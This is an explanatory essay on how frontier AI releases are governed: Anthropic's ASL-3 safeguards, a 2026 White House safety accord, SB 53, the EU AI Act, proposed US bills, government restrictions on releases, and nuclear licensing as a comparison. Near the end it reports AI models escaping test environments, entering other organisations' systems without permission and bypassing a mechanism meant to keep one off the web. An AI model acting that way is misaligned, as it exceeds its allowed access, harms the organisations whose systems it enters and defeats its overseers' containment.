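Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company first used the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The ASL-3 safeguards were meant to stop people from using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to make the model harder to steal.

Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the need for them, as it had for every earlier model. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, called the step "precautionary and provisional", and the company had not concluded that the model was dangerous enough to need the protections. In one trial described in the model's system card, people drew up mock plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with help from Opus 4 scored about two and a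 half times as high as those who had only the internet.

The burden of proof therefore fell on the claim that the model was safe without the extra safeguards. An invented example shows why this can be sensible. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if the model really could help someone build such a weapon. They are worth having if the chance that the model has this ability is more than:

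$20 million / $10 billion = 0.2%

The company should then leave out the safeguards only if it is at least 99.8% confident that the model lacks the ability, which is far more confidence than tests on proxy tasks can usually support.

After deciding to use the safeguards, Anthropic had to judge whether they worked. According to Stelling and colleagues, the target was that people with realistic resources would be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The target had no numerical threshold for "highly unlikely" or "consistently", and Anthropic decided for itself whether the safeguards met it.

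The company has since become more open about its evidence. Under its April 2026 policy, it promises to publish risk reports and gives outside reviewers private versions, as Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview that month, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British organisations evaluated the model independently. But key parts of the risk report remained secret, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety results. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this example because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure observable at the time.

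The 2026 rewrite weakened the policy in one respect by loosening an earlier promise to hold a model back until adequate safeguards were in place. Outsiders can now see more of the argument for a release than they could in 2025, but the company has more freedom to go ahead if the argument is weak.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor should then assess the controls, and a committee of the board should oversee everyone involved and make sure problems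 get fixed.

The companies already did some of this, according to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026). The accord set no dates, so officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December. The companies will form internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for their controls by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

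On this timetable, an auditor could start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord requires good practice, and its audits could become part of a demonstration of safety if the auditors test whether the safeguards achieve a stated result. But the accord is voluntary and gives no one the legal power to stop a release. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

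### What the laws and bills demand

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make them vague, because a precise safeguard target is easier to miss.

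The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, and companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Before releasing each model, they must also write a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The report is a demonstration of safety, but the developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. The Act allows the European Commission to intervene after release, for example by having the model restricted or withdrawn.

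In the United States, members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals for frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what a developer must show and who checks it:

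- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations to do the checking.

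| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main demand | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Good practice | The company |
| SB 53 | State law | Good practice, made public | The company, though the state can fine it |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of complying with a law | Demonstration | The company at first, then the European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Good practice, checked by outsiders | The government, if it finds a model dangerous |
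| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Demonstration | The government, if it finds a model too dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Prior approval | The government, by withholding approval |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because it could also limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. However, MONITOR is stricter about the burden of proof. If the evidence about a model is ambiguous, a government that has to justify blocking it may have to allow it, whereas a licensing system keeps the model off the market until the developer produces better evidence.

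The proposals have changed quickly. The first version of FRONTIER, in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

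### When the government said no

The American government has already stopped releases without any of these bills. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them. Officials worried that such models could find software flaws for hackers to exploit. Two weeks later they let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as a safer version of Mythos, was still unavailable.

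That same day OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that an executive order earlier in the month had set up government vetting for up to 30 days before release. The order called participation voluntary, and officials were still working out the process.

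The decision about Fable 5 is hard to judge because the public could not see the government's evidence. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on the model and found no risks that publicly available models didn't also pose. Lori Trahan, the congresswoman behind FRONTIER, complained that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

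In July CNBC reported that the administration was choosing which organisations could use the latest models, which the developers had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the CNBC report. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

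### How this differs from licensing a reactor

Nuclear operators also arrange and pay for independent assessments, as Nuclear Electric did at Sizewell B, so AI companies will not be unusual in hiring their own auditors. But in nuclear licensing, the regulator's inspectors then judge whether all the evidence is good enough. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the result doesn't need a regulator's approval. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to the nuclear system because the government would do its own testing.

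A nuclear inspector can demand documents, and missing information counts against the operator's claim. Outside reviewers of AI models depend much more on what companies and governments allow them to see. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos Preview in the spring. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. That may be a good reason for a delay, but it means fewer independent reviewers can examine the evidence.

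British inspectors and operators try to agree on techniques early in a project, using public guidance. AI has no equally settled list of techniques. The companies that signed the accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and Deutscher mentions a framework for AI audits that the start-up AIUC wrote with advice from several AI companies. It makes sense to consult developers, because they know the most about their models, but a standard that only developers helped to write could leave out the tests they would be most likely to fail.

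AI developers also try to influence the law. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic gave to lawmakers could make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. This is a commentator's reading of a leaked draft, but it is a good reason for legislators to get advice from people who don't sell models.

The two systems have become most alike in their power to refuse. After June 2026, it was clear that the American government could keep an AI model off the market. But at Sizewell B, the nuclear regulator refused a specific claim about the software, so the operator knew what the rest of its case had to make up for. A refusal is much less useful to a developer, and to the public, when nobody has published the claim that the model failed to support.

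### Should developers have to demonstrate safety before release?

The main argument for a strict rule is that society may not be able to learn from AI accidents as it did from aircraft accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, and that a model's abilities can improve unexpectedly or might be hidden by the model. A company can't recall a model once somebody has copied it, although it can switch off the version on its own computers.

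A strict rule would also improve developers' incentives. A company that has to demonstrate safety before releasing a model has a reason to pay for better tests, whereas a company that may release any model nobody has shown to be dangerous benefits from not looking hard for dangers. A rule that applies to every company also reduces the temptation to cut corners for fear that a competitor might release its model first.

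The strongest practical objection is that current tests can't support anything like 99.9% confidence that a general-purpose model won't contribute to a catastrophe. A regulator that insisted on such confidence would have to ban new models or accept documents that only appeared to provide it. Accepting such documents could be worse than having no rule, because people would trust the approval.

Delay can also harm people other than the developer. Models like Mythos can help defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers use them. Stamos argued that the restrictions on Fable 5 would hurt the United States in its competition with China, whose own models posed the same risks and remained available. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol as a temporary step but did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default.

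The size of these costs affects how much evidence to demand. In the earlier example, a 0.2% chance that the model was dangerous was enough to justify safeguards costing $20 million. If keeping the model off the market would cost society $2 billion in lost benefits, the chance would have to be above 20% to justify doing so, and higher still if safeguards were already in place. But if a dangerous model were expected to cause $1 trillion in harm instead of $10 billion, even a 0.2% chance would justify keeping it back. Disagreements about prior approval may therefore be more about the size of the harm than about the quality of the tests.

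Approval before release also comes too late to prevent some harms. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. A rule that covers only public release would require no evidence before tests like these. The SAFE AI Act's provision for testing before internal use would help, but most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

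Releasing a model in stages is a reasonable compromise, for the same reasons as with self-driving cars. A developer could give a model to a few vetted users once it had shown that the safeguards were good enough for that group, then provide more evidence before each expansion. But a small group of security specialists will use a model very differently from the general public, so a month without incidents among 20 approved customers is weak evidence of what will happen when millions of people can try to misuse it.
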